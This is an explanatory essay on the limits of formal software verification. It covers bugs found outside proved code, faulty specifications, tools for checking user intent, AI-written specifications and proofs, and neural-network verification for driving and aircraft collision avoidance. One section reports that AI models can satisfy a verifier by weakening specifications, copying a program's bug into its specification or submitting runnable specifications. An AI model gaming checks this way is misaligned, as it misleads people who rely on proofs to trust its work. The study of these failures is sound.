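In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved it correct in the proof assistant Lean. One of the main theorems is that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(*data*)) = *data*.

Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this equation, so it needs to be read alongside lean-zip's other proofs, which cover the compression format. The equation applies only to files that lean-zip compressed, but an attacker would supply a file from elsewhere.

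*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes using an AI agent to fuzz a verified program, which means running it on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. The theorems and documentation had been removed so that signs that the code was verified would not lead the agent to give up. Sixteen fuzzers completed 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the code that the proofs cover, but found two flaws outside it.

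One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. The code used the file size stated in the archive without checking it, so a 156-byte file claiming to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The programmer had described the stripped code as containing only verified code, which shows how easily even somebody examining a system closely can misjudge which parts are verified.

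The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requests 24 + *n* bytes of memory, but 64-bit arithmetic wraps around to zero at 2^64. If *n* is 2^64 − 1, the sum is 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into that space. No proof about lean-zip could have exposed this, since every such proof assumes that the runtime works.

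The clean result for the application code is impressive, but it is only partly due to the proofs. Lean prevents most memory errors in any program, even one with no proofs. The fuzzing also checked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so the 105 million runs are weaker evidence that the decompressed files were correct than that the code was free of those errors.

### Thirteen flaws in verified cryptography

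Kobeissi examined two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs, and reported 13 vulnerabilities. Nine were in unverified code. One of them confused the order in which different processors store bytes and caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

Another bug involved nonces, numbers that an encryption program must never use twice with the same key. Symbolic Software (2026), Kobeissi's firm, explained that hpke-rs took its nonces from a 32-bit counter, which returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the nonces repeat. An eavesdropper could then recover the contents of some messages. When compiled for debugging, the library stops with an error at that point, but the version that users run continues without warning.

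The remaining four flaws were in specifications and proofs. Three concerned ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key, and Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* describes them in detail. In the simplest, the specification used the wrong constant for rounding. To expand a *d*-bit number *y*, the standard requires

⌊(3329*y* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*⌋,

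where the brackets mean rounding down. The specification added 1,664 in place of 2^(*d*−1). With *d* = 1, the number 0 should expand to 0, but the specification gave 832. Symbolic Software claimed that the two formulas disagree on every input at all five sizes that ML-KEM uses. This is true at four of the sizes, but at 11 bits they agree on about 69% of inputs, including zero.

The second error was a missing step in the specification of encryption, which meant that it added numbers in two incompatible representations. The third was a supposed proof that a function returning 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, only returns 0 or 1. Somebody had apparently copied it from the one-bit version without updating it.

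A proof checker should have rejected all three. According to Symbolic Software, the project's default settings made the checker accept the relevant modules without checking them, and no automated process ever changed those settings, although the documentation listed at least two of the modules as fully verified. In both specification errors, the program that users run was right, so a real attempt to prove that it matched the specification would have failed and exposed the mistake.

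Symbolic Software is in an open dispute with Cryspen, the company that makes the libraries. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and later adopted them under the chief executive's name. Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, answered that the company had never claimed to have verified everything. He wrote that its repositories document what each proof covers, and that libcrux is a young library in pre-release. He also said that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and that Cryspen reran its proofs before accepting any change. According to flyingpenguin, a blog critical of the company, he later conceded to The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

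Cryspen has a reasonable defence on the ML-KEM flaws because they were in specifications and proofs, not in the code that ran. But people who choose a library for its proofs need to know whether anyone has checked them, and the documentation appears to have been wrong on that point. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The two projects differed significantly in how well they documented their proofs, ran them automatically and explained their scope.

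### Four kinds of fault

The faults fall into four kinds, which call for different remedies.

| Kind of fault | Examples | Would specifying the effect have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Code that no proof covered | lean-zip's archive reader; CompCert's front end; the repeating nonces | Often, if somebody carried the proof through to the effect |
| False assumption about what lies beneath | Lean's runtime; CompCert's PowerPC model | Rarely |
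| Wrong or missing specification | ML-KEM's rounding constant and missing step | Often |
| Faulty proof | The 12-bit numbers that supposedly fit in one bit | No, but running the checker would have |

Code that the proofs did not cover accounts for 21 of the 31 faults in the distributed systems, lean-zip and the cryptographic libraries, if the layer around the distributed protocols counts as uncovered. The 31 faults are not a random sample. The lean-zip experiment, for example, could not have found a mistake in a specification, because the programmer had deleted the specifications. But the results from CompCert and HACL\* also suggest that faults are most common in uncovered code.

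Stating an effect can expose uncovered code because the proof must then cover everything the effect depends on. Suppose the requirement is that an eavesdropper cannot read a message. The encryption method protects the message only if no nonce repeats, so the engineer has to prove that the counter generating the nonces never repeats a value. That proof fails because the counter repeats at message 4,294,967,297. A proof that the encryption algorithm follows its standard does not cover the counter.

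The ML-KEM rounding mistake would have come to light in a similar way if somebody had tried to prove from the specification that the recipient recovers what the sender encrypted, because the proof would have failed almost at once. ML-KEM adds small random errors to each message, and the correct formula tolerates errors of up to about 832 in either direction. Under the faulty specification, a 0 becomes 832, and an error of just +1 turns it into a 1.

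Lean's runtime is a different case, because an engineer who specified that users get their files back would still have to assume that the runtime reserves as much memory as the program requests. Writing down this assumption might lead somebody to test it, but most people probably wouldn't, because it sounds obviously true. Fuzzing and proofs that extend to the machine code are better remedies.

Cryptographic libraries and compilers also have unusually clear specifications, because they have published standards. Wrong specifications seem to matter more in systems that deal with markets and people. Sorensen lists blockchain programs that lost money while behaving exactly as written. Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, lost about $77 million in 2022, for instance, after somebody briefly borrowed enough tokens to win a vote there. Nancy Leveson, who had signed the letter against Fetzer, later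 wrote in a column quoted by egdaylight that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". She also repeated Smith's point that formal verification shows only that two formal models are consistent.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Proofs used to take so much work that most software had none, and mostly specialists cared what a proof covered and what it missed. AI has changed this quickly. In October 2026, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

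The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that pass an input to some of a library's functions. The researchers automatically converted these tests into specifications, and Claude wrote the proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines. During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One of them, in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, let an input overflow the memory set aside for it.

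Claude proved something narrower than the correctness of 123 libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each of 239 compiled test programs exits normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer wrote into the code). The proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, and the test programs do only one thing at a time. Each proof covers only the functions that its test program calls.

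Within those limits, the proofs give a much stronger guarantee than the fuzzing they replace. They cover compiled machine code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted, but each proof applies to only one compiled version. Most laptops and servers use x86 or Arm processors, so their users run different machine code. A week later, Leip (2026) reported a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86 in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, and called x86 notably harder to model than RISC-V.

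The larger limitation is that not crashing is a very weak specification of what a library should do. A library that reads invoices could pass every proof and still return the wrong price, unless one of the assertions checked it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such mistakes, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work, and notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. In the October project, Claude proved a more demanding property of the zlib code in the Linux kernel, that it follows RFC 1950, the standard published in 1996 for its compressed format. This proof was possible because the standard defines the correct output.

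## Checking that a formal specification says what the user meant

Most programs have no published standard like RFC 1950 that defines the correct output. Often the user has only written a request in a sentence or two of English, and somebody has to turn it into a specification before anyone can prove the program correct. Shuvendu Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap. In *Intent Formalization* he argues that the gap has always existed but AI agents make it worse, because they write code faster than people can review it and their mistakes look plausible.

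His example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], some people would keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4]. Others would remove every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. A language model typically keeps one copy of each number without asking which result the user wants.

Lahiri suggests settling the matter with a formal postcondition. For a user who wants repeated numbers removed entirely, it requires that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and that every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. This rules out [1, 2, 3, 4], because 2 occurs twice in the input. But it isn't quite what the user meant, because [1, 1, 3, 4] and [4, 3, 1] both satisfy it. The user would surely object to the repeated 1, and might object to the reversed order.

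A verifier cannot compare a specification with an intention that exists only in the user's head, so Lahiri concludes that only the user can finally judge whether the specification is correct. Tests and documentation help only as far as they reflect what the user wants, and the user may never have thought about the order.

### Soundness and completeness

Many users cannot read a formal postcondition, but they can usually say what a program should return for a particular input. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) uses such examples to score specifications without needing a program. Let *T* be a set of tests, each pairing an input *i* with a correct output *o*, and let φ(*i*, *o*) mean that the specification accepts *o* as an output for *i*.

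- **Soundness.** The specification is sound with respect to *T* if φ(*i*, *o*) is true for every pair in *T*.
- **Completeness.** Alter the outputs in *T* to produce a set of new pairs (*i*, *o*′). The specification's completeness is the fraction of these altered pairs for which φ(*i*, *o*′) is false.

Neither soundness nor completeness is enough alone. The trivial specification "true" accepts every output, so it is sound but has a completeness of 0, while "false" rejects every output, so it has a completeness of 1 but is not sound.

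One task Lahiri examined was to find the elements that two arrays share. GPT-4 had written a specification for it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The specification required every value in the result to appear in both arrays and prohibited duplicates in the result. The researchers who compiled the tasks had reviewed it by hand and given it their top label, "strong".

For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the correct output is [4, 5]. Here is how three specifications treat that output and five possible alterations of it:

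| Output | "True" | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] (correct) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| [4] | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| [5] | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| [4, 6] | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| [4, 5, 7] | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| [4, 5, 5] | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| **Completeness** | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

GPT-4's specification requires every value in the result to be in both arrays, but doesn't require the result to include all such values, so a program could satisfy it by always returning the empty list. Lahiri's tool, which makes its alterations at random, also gave the specification 0.6. Replacing "only if" with "if and only if" corrects it, because a value is then in the result exactly when it is in both arrays. The corrected version still accepts [5, 4], as it should, since nobody asked for a particular order. For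 this reason, Lahiri decided against a stricter measure that would require a specification to allow only one output.

He had checked 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection when he published, and found at least two more that the reviewers had overrated. One was for a function that returns the largest difference between any two elements of a list. The specification required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so a program could return a million for [1, 2] and still satisfy it. He also found mistakes in the tests, including one where somebody had copied the cube of 5 as 25. A correct specification fails that test, so a specification that appears unsound may be correct and the test wrong.

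A verifier may also fail to prove something true. To confirm that 97 is prime, for example, it has to rule out every possible divisor, and it may stop before it finishes. Lahiri's tool therefore tries the altered outputs only after the verifier has proved that the specification accepts all the correct ones. He conjectured that the proofs would be similar enough that a failure on an altered output would mean the specification really rejects it. That seems reasonable for small changes to a list.

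Both scores depend on which inputs the tests include. If every test of "remove duplicates" used a list without repeats, a specification that keeps one copy of each repeated item and one that keeps none could both get full marks, because they agree on all such lists. To tell them apart, the user has to see a list with repeats.

### TiCoder

TiCoder is a tool that looks for such inputs, and Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, explained how it works. The user types a request, and a language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of candidate tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program and gives each test *t* the score

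*s*(*t*) = min(*P*, *F*) / max(*P*, *F*),

where *P* is the number of programs that pass the test and *F* is the number that fail it. An even split scores 1, and a test that every program passes scores 0. TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score and asks whether it is right. It then discards the programs that disagree with the answer and repeats the process with those that are left. The best test is an even split because either answer then eliminates half of the programs.

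Suppose the user wants a function that returns true for two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. One test requires the function to return true for "aa_bb_cc", and two of three candidate programs pass it. The test's score is 1/2. If the user rejects the test because the text has three runs, TiCoder discards the two programs that passed and keeps the third. A test that requires true for "aa_bb" scores 0 if all three programs pass it, and asking about it would waste the user's time.

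TiCoder relies on the candidate programs giving different outputs. If every program the model writes keeps one copy of each duplicated element, every test scores 0, and TiCoder has no basis for choosing to ask about [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] before any other list. Mistakes the model makes consistently are therefore the hardest for TiCoder to find. More varied candidates would help, though Lahiri notes that generating them becomes expensive for long programs.

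Fakhoury and colleagues tried TiCoder on 15 programmers. In each of three short tasks, participants had to find the one correct program among five. With an ordinary assistant that displayed all five, they were right 40% of the time. When they first used TiCoder to judge whether two tests were right, they were right about the program 84% of the time, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.001). In another version, they had to supply the expected output themselves, and 64% of their judgements were correct, which was not a significant improvement. Participants reported a much lower mental load with both versions of TiCoder and took slightly less time, although the difference in time could have been due to chance.

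*Intent Formalization* gives the same figures but calls the participants professional developers, while the original paper lists nine of the 15 as academics, whom it describes as PhD students. Fifteen right-or-wrong answers cannot average 0.84, so that figure may be an estimate from the statistical model, or some answers may be missing. The study is encouraging, but it was small and its tasks were far simpler than most professional work.

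The user may be the only judge of a specification, but participants sometimes judged wrongly. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who was shown the list [1, 2, 4, 6] with the answer 0 agreed that it was right, but half of those who had to work out the answer themselves said 3. After such a mistake, TiCoder discards the correct program because its output differs from the user's answer. Fakhoury and colleagues also warned that people might have accepted 3 if the tool had suggested it.

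### From 1 task in 161 to 59

In 2025, AI systems were poor at writing specifications and worse at proofs. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) set 189 small programming tasks in Lean. The best general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of them, a good specification for 52.3% and a successful proof for 4.9%. (The paper swaps Lahiri's meanings of "sound" and "complete".) *CLEVER* (2025), a benchmark of 161 tasks, was stricter. The model had to write a specification and prove it equivalent to one written by a person, then write a program and prove that it met the human-written specification. No system completed more than one task.

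Models quickly got better at writing proofs, especially where the verifier automated much of the proving. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models the specifications and asked only for the code and the proof. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean.

By May 2026, AI agents could do most of what CLEVER tests, and its human-written specifications had become the main obstacle. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Under the benchmark's own rules, the best agent completed 59 of the 161 tasks. But the researchers also found faults in 80 of the human-written specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted all of these findings. When the agents proved their programs correct against specifications they had written themselves,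 the one using Claude succeeded on 151 of the 157 tasks that were possible. This count relies on the agent's judgement that its specifications were reasonable readings of the tasks, although the researchers inspected its arguments.

Fifteen of the faulty specifications used "and" where they needed "if ... then". For instance, "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest item" might become "the list is not empty, and the result is its largest item". No program can satisfy the second version on an empty list. Other faults allowed wrong programs to satisfy the specification. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the faulty specifications, so a successful proof was little evidence that a specification was right.

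Specifications could also pass CLEVER's equivalence test trivially. The test counts two specifications as equivalent if every program that satisfies either one also satisfies the other, so two specifications that no program can satisfy will pass, even if one is about sorting and the other about prime numbers. Claude proved two such equivalences, both on tasks with faults that the audit had identified.

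Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, checked each specification against correct and altered outputs, much as Lahiri had, rather than testing for equivalence. They used the proof assistant Rocq and models from late 2025 and earlier. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote a specification that passed every check for only 28% of 164 tasks, which looks poor beside the audit of CLEVER, a benchmark that draws on the same collection of programming problems. More than a fifth of Gemini's specifications were not valid Rocq, which is a real failure, but much of the remaining shortfall probably came from its proofs. Even when given specifications that experts had written, Gemini could prove that they accepted all the correct outputs for only 30% of the tasks.

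The audit's high scores are also for small, self-contained functions. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) found that even on 40 tasks of this kind, none of the 24 models they tested got every formalisation right. They recommended checking the formalisations with a good set of tests.

### Specifications that repeat the program's mistakes

An AI system that only has to satisfy a verifier can do so by weakening the specification. Bursuc and colleagues used language models to translate specifications between languages, and had a model check that the translation had not replaced a postcondition with "true". When they inspected a sample by hand, they still found a few specifications that trivial programs could satisfy. Some were weak because of careless translation, and others because people had left out part of the requirement.

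A completeness score immediately exposes the specification "true". A specification that is detailed and precise but merely restates the code is harder to notice. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, give an example in which a program has to count the cells in a rhombus. A rhombus of order 1 is a single cell, and each larger one adds every cell that shares a side with the previous one. The correct program returns 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 specified that the result equals 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1, and the verifier approved the specification at once.

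When GPT-5.5 was also given the requirement, it defined the count as 1 for order 1, with each later order *n* adding 4(*n* − 1) cells. This definition is closer to what the user asked for, but it counted as a failure because the verifier could not prove that it matched the formula. A benchmark that rewards successful verification would score the specification copied from the code higher. If the programmer had mistakenly written 2*n*(*n* + 1) + 1, which gives 5 cells for order 1, the copied specification would have contained the same mistake and passed.

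Wang and colleagues tested how often models write specifications that are faithful to the requirement. They gave three models 903 incorrect C programs, each with its requirement, without saying that the programs were wrong. A faithful specification should make verification of these programs fail. GPT-5.5 wrote one for 26% of the programs, and GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro did nearly as well. The models ran without their reasoning modes, and the automatic grading was strict. When people examined 50 of GPT-5.5's specifications, they judged 15 correct, while the grading program accepted only seven.

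The most dangerous result, a wrong program passing, happened in 185 of the 2,709 attempts (about 7%). In 111 of these, the specification reproduced the program's mistake, and in the other 74 it was too weak to reveal the mistake.

Wang and colleagues had the models first work out the postcondition from the requirement, then revise the specification using the verifier's messages. Across the three models, this raised the share of faithful specifications from 25% to 29%, though for GPT-5.5 the revisions slightly reduced the share. A failed verification shows that the program and the specification disagree, but not which of them is wrong, so a model may change a correct specification to match a bug in the program.

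A model can also copy in the other direction, by submitting a runnable specification as its answer. The proof then shows only that the code equals itself. CLEVER prevents this by requiring specifications that a computer cannot execute. Yang and colleagues thought this rule was too strict for judging specifications, because about 40% of those their experts wrote contained runnable recursive functions, and removing these functions made the proofs harder.

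### What people still have to check

Nobody has to read an AI-written proof that a proof checker has accepted. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that as proofs become automatic, the difficulty will move to knowing whether the properties proved are the ones people cared about. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis for a programme at the British research agency ARIA, Ammann likewise expects that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme seeks tools that help people examine both by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

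This division of labour makes sense, but it may save less reading than one would hope. In VERINA, the median specification is four lines long and the median program nine, but the longest specification is 62 lines and the longest program 38. People also have to notice what is missing from a specification, and the reviewers of the shared-elements specification failed to do so even though it was only two lines long.

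AI systems can do some of this reviewing. The people who wrote CLEVER had missed its 80 faults, but agents using GPT-5.4 and Kimi, working separately from Claude, found nearly all of them between them. The three agents were less consistent in recognising ambiguity. The audit concluded that 13 task descriptions had more than one defensible reading, but all three agents recognised this in only eight.

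Listing every reading doesn't show which one the user wants. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for all the admissible readings of each task on which it had not yet matched the human author. This raised the number of matches from 61 to 65 among the 80 tasks with sound specifications. The disagreements were mostly about how to handle unusual inputs, such as an empty list, and only the person who wants the program can decide that.

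Even when the user has decided everything, the specification covers only what the program should return. Lahiri's tests pair inputs with outputs, and TiCoder asks the user about the same pairs. The thermostat's rule could score perfectly on such tests even if the sensor were beside the radiator. Lahiri lists programs with side effects and changing state as an open problem, but the sensor's position is outside the program.

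Suppose a clinic wants to remove duplicates from its patient records, keeping one copy of each and counting two records as duplicates if the name and date of birth match. An AI agent writes the specification, the clinic's manager approves every test, and the agent proves that the program meets the specification. The clinic needs one record for each patient, but the program ensures this only if no two patients share a name and date of birth. If two do, the program will delete one patient's record, as specified. The receptionist who books in both patients could have warned the manager, but would have had to know about the assumption.

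## Verified neural networks and the safety of the whole system

The clinic could have prevented that deletion with a better definition of a duplicate record. But for many neural network tasks, such as finding pedestrians in a camera image, nobody can write a definition.

A neural network is a long calculation whose numbers come from training on examples. In the most common design, each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds some constants and replaces any negative results with zero. No programmer chose the weights individually, so there is little internal behaviour to usefully specify. Researchers instead mostly prove properties of the interface, meaning how the outputs relate to the inputs in a single use of the network.

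### What researchers prove about a network

A typical property is robustness. Suppose a network labels an image, *x*₀, as a stop sign. It is robust around *x*₀ if it gives the same label to every image whose pixel values each differ from those of *x*₀ by at most a small amount, ε. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the report on a contest for verification tools, gives classifying noisy images correctly as an example of open-loop verification, which concerns only the network's outputs. In closed-loop verification, the network controls something, such as a car that has to keep a safe distance. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that the specification is then about the car's states.

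Nobody can test every image within ε of *x*₀, so verification tools calculate bounds on the output. For example, suppose a network has one input, *x*, between 0 and 2, and two neurons, max(0, *x*) and max(0, *x* − 1). Its output is the first neuron minus the second. The first neuron lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output must lie between −1 and 2. These bounds are correct but loose, because the true range is 0 to 1. A tool can tighten them by splitting the problem at *x* = 1, where the second neuron switches on. Below that point the output is *x*, and above it the output is *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. A tool can't try every possible split in a larger network. If each of 300 neurons can be on or off, there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

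A robust network can still be wrong. If it labels a photograph of a pedestrian as a lamp post, robustness only means that it makes the same mistake on all very similar photographs. Somebody has to supply the right label for *x*₀. The proof covers only images within ε of *x*₀, and a photograph of the same pedestrian one step later usually differs by much more than that.

An engineer would prefer to prove that the network detects every pedestrian, but the proof would need a formula that is true of exactly those images that show a pedestrian. Nobody knows such a formula for the 1.8 million numbers in a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels. A definition in English would be imprecise too, since people could disagree about a figure on a poster or a child with only a hand visible behind a parked car. In Jackson and Zave's terms, people can designate pedestrians by recognising them, but the machine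 and the environment share only the pixels. Developers use labelled photographs instead of a definition, and the labels give the right answer only for those photographs.

### Starting from the whole system

Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry proposed specifying the whole system first. Their example is a car with automatic emergency braking, in which a network processes camera images and a controller applies the brakes. The moving car must keep a minimum distance from every object. Distance is easy to define, and engineers can work back from this requirement to what the network has to achieve.

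Suppose the car travels at 15 metres per second, brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared and must stop at least 2 metres short of a pedestrian. It needs 15 metres to stop, so it must start braking by the time the pedestrian is 17 metres away. If the pedestrian comes into view at 47 metres and the camera takes 20 images a second, the network receives 40 images before the car must brake. As long as the car keeps braking once it has started, the network needs to detect the pedestrian in only one of them, so safety doesn't require a detection in every image. However, 99% accuracy over all images might not be enough, because the 1% could include all 40 images of one pedestrian.

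Verification still requires a description of the environment. Seshia and his colleagues pointed out that if the description lets other road users do anything at all, a crash is always possible and no car can pass verification. They suggested using probabilities where the data are good enough.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) derives the network's entire specification for a simpler system. A car with a learned cruise control follows another that drives at a constant speed, and the gap between them must never reach zero. The derivation starts from a control envelope, which is a rule that permits a range of accelerations in each situation, and a proof that any controller obeying the rule is safe.

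For example, suppose the car is closing on the one in front at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and chooses a new acceleration every tenth of a second. It needs 10 metres to slow to the other car's speed. With a gap of 11.2 metres, such a rule might allow it to hold its speed for the next tenth of a second, since 10.2 metres would then remain. The car could not accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, because it would then need 10.4 metres and have less than 10.2. With a gap of 11 metres, it would have to brake.

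The remaining step is to prove that the network always outputs an acceleration that the envelope permits. Like robustness, this property relates the network's input to its output in a single use, but it is derived from the safety requirement. This proof and the proof about the envelope together show that the car never hits the one in front, however long the journey. The method works only where engineers already have a proved envelope. They have one for following a car and for avoiding another aircraft, but not for recognising a pedestrian.

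### Networks that advise an aircraft to turn

The ACAS Xu system helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its designers computed a huge table that scores each piece of advice the system could give in each situation. The table strained the memory of certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate an early version of it in about a thousandth of the space. These networks became one of the most popular benchmarks for neural network verification, and tools still competed on them in 2025. Because the networks approximate an early prototype rather than the fielded system, their failures are not evidence about aircraft in service.

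The system has 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. Once a second, it picks one based on its previous advice (five possible values) and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same height (for which it uses nine values). The network receives the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, and both aircraft's speeds. It then advises its own aircraft (the ownship) to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or reports that there is no conflict.

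One property that researchers set out to verify is that an aircraft collision avoidance network commands a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) called properties of this type "only sanity checks". Networks that commanded a left turn one second and a right turn the next would satisfy this property, but the aircraft would fly almost straight at the intruder.

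The property that matters is that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally while they are at the same height. Aviation calls this a near mid-air collision, and "collision" below means the same. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that it cannot happen. As with the turnstile, they needed assumptions about the environment, and they chose favourable ones:

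- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The ownship also keeps a constant speed, and carries out every turn exactly and at once.
- The sensors are perfect.

A proof under these assumptions would provide little evidence about real flights, in which intruders turn and pilots hesitate. Finding a collision would be more informative, because the assumptions rule out a faulty sensor or a slow pilot as the cause.

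### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran first changed the system so that it rounds the positions, speeds and headings before a network receives them. The networks then have a finite number of possible inputs, and a computer can run them on each one. The method does not require calculating bounds on the neurons, so it works for a network of any size or design, as long as it has few inputs.

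They then started from the collisions, which make up a tiny part of all possible encounters. With positions rounded to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, they divided the collision states into 1,267,200 groups. The computer treats each group as follows:

1. It takes the advice that the ownship was following, say a weak right turn, and runs the equations of flight backwards to find every state one second earlier that leads into the group.
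2. It runs the networks on the rounded versions of those states and keeps the ones in which the advice would indeed have been a weak right turn.
3. If any remaining state has the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, the search has reached a legitimate starting state, from which the system allows a collision.
4. Otherwise it repeats the process from the remaining states. If none remain, no encounter can end in that group.

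A collision found this way occurs in the rounded system, so Bak and Tran replayed it with the original networks. If the original system avoided the collision, they made the rounding finer and searched again. They proved that this process eventually either finds a collision in the original system or shows that the rounded one is safe.

### The collisions they found

The search usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. Bak and Tran described four of these collisions in detail.

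| Ownship speed (feet per second) | Intruder speed (feet per second) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder was in range, but the ownship was too slow to get clear |
| 114 | 1,100 | The ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back |
| 964 | 1,198 | The system kept turning the ownship right in the final seconds, which seems to have caused an avoidable collision |
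| 111 | 390 | The advice switched from weak left to strong right when the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees |

The collision at 114 feet per second is the most worrying. The starting positions and speeds that Bak and Tran published imply that the aircraft would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if neither had turned. But after following the system's advice for a minute, the ownship was 254 feet from the intruder.

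Researchers originally evaluated the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters, measuring risk by comparing the number of collisions with and without the system. As with Waymo's average, a system can score well on this measure and still fail seriously in particular situations. The prototype may well have prevented far more collisions than it caused. Its designers never aimed for zero collisions, since the table also penalised unnecessary alerts.

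Random simulation would have been a poor way to find these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters between aircraft at the same height, which averaged about 17 collisions per batch. When the aircraft started at different heights, the average was about one collision in every 14 batches. The backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second. In all 150 million same-height encounters, no intruder slower than 928 feet per second collided, so an engineer might have concluded from the simulations that slower intruders were safe.

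### A proof for very fast aircraft

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship, so Bak and Tran tried again with its speed restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With finer rounding, they proved that the system is safe at these speeds. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. But the range is roughly 590 to 710 knots, which is faster than airliners and most drones cruise. They could not extend the proof down to 950 feet per second because of the collision at 964.

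The proof applies to the system with rounding, not to the original networks. An operator who wanted the guarantee would have to install the rounding step, which might slightly worsen the advice. Bak and Tran also checked for collisions only once a second, although aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second can cross the danger zone in half a second. They suggested a way to cover the time between checks.

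Julian and Kochenderfer had earlier worked forwards from the start of an encounter. They used simpler networks, which they trained themselves, and fixed the aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. They divided the possible encounters into 74 million cells and used a verification tool to find all the advice that the networks could give in each. From this they calculated which cells the aircraft could reach a second later, and repeated the calculation until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. The final set contained no collisions, and the aircraft always stayed at least 1,046 feet apart. Analysing the networks took 227 hours of processor time.

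The result depended heavily on the assumptions. The proof failed when Julian and Kochenderfer let the turn rates vary slightly, although retraining the networks to give earlier warnings allowed a little variation. It also failed when the intruder was as fast as the ownship, and when the measured position could be wrong by up to 5%. In a similar system that advises pilots to climb or descend, a three-second delay made the proof fail. A pilot still following old advice to climb could pass above the intruder just after the system had advised a descent, and the system would then reverse its advice again. They fixed this by preventing a second reversal.

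The forward method overestimates where the aircraft can go, so its proof can fail even when no collision is possible. The backward search is more useful for finding faults, because each collision it reports can be replayed.

### What closed-loop tools can handle

Developers of closed-loop tools compare them in a friendly competition each year. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools and 12 benchmark problems. One tool had become much faster, but the tools proved and disproved essentially the same things as in 2025.

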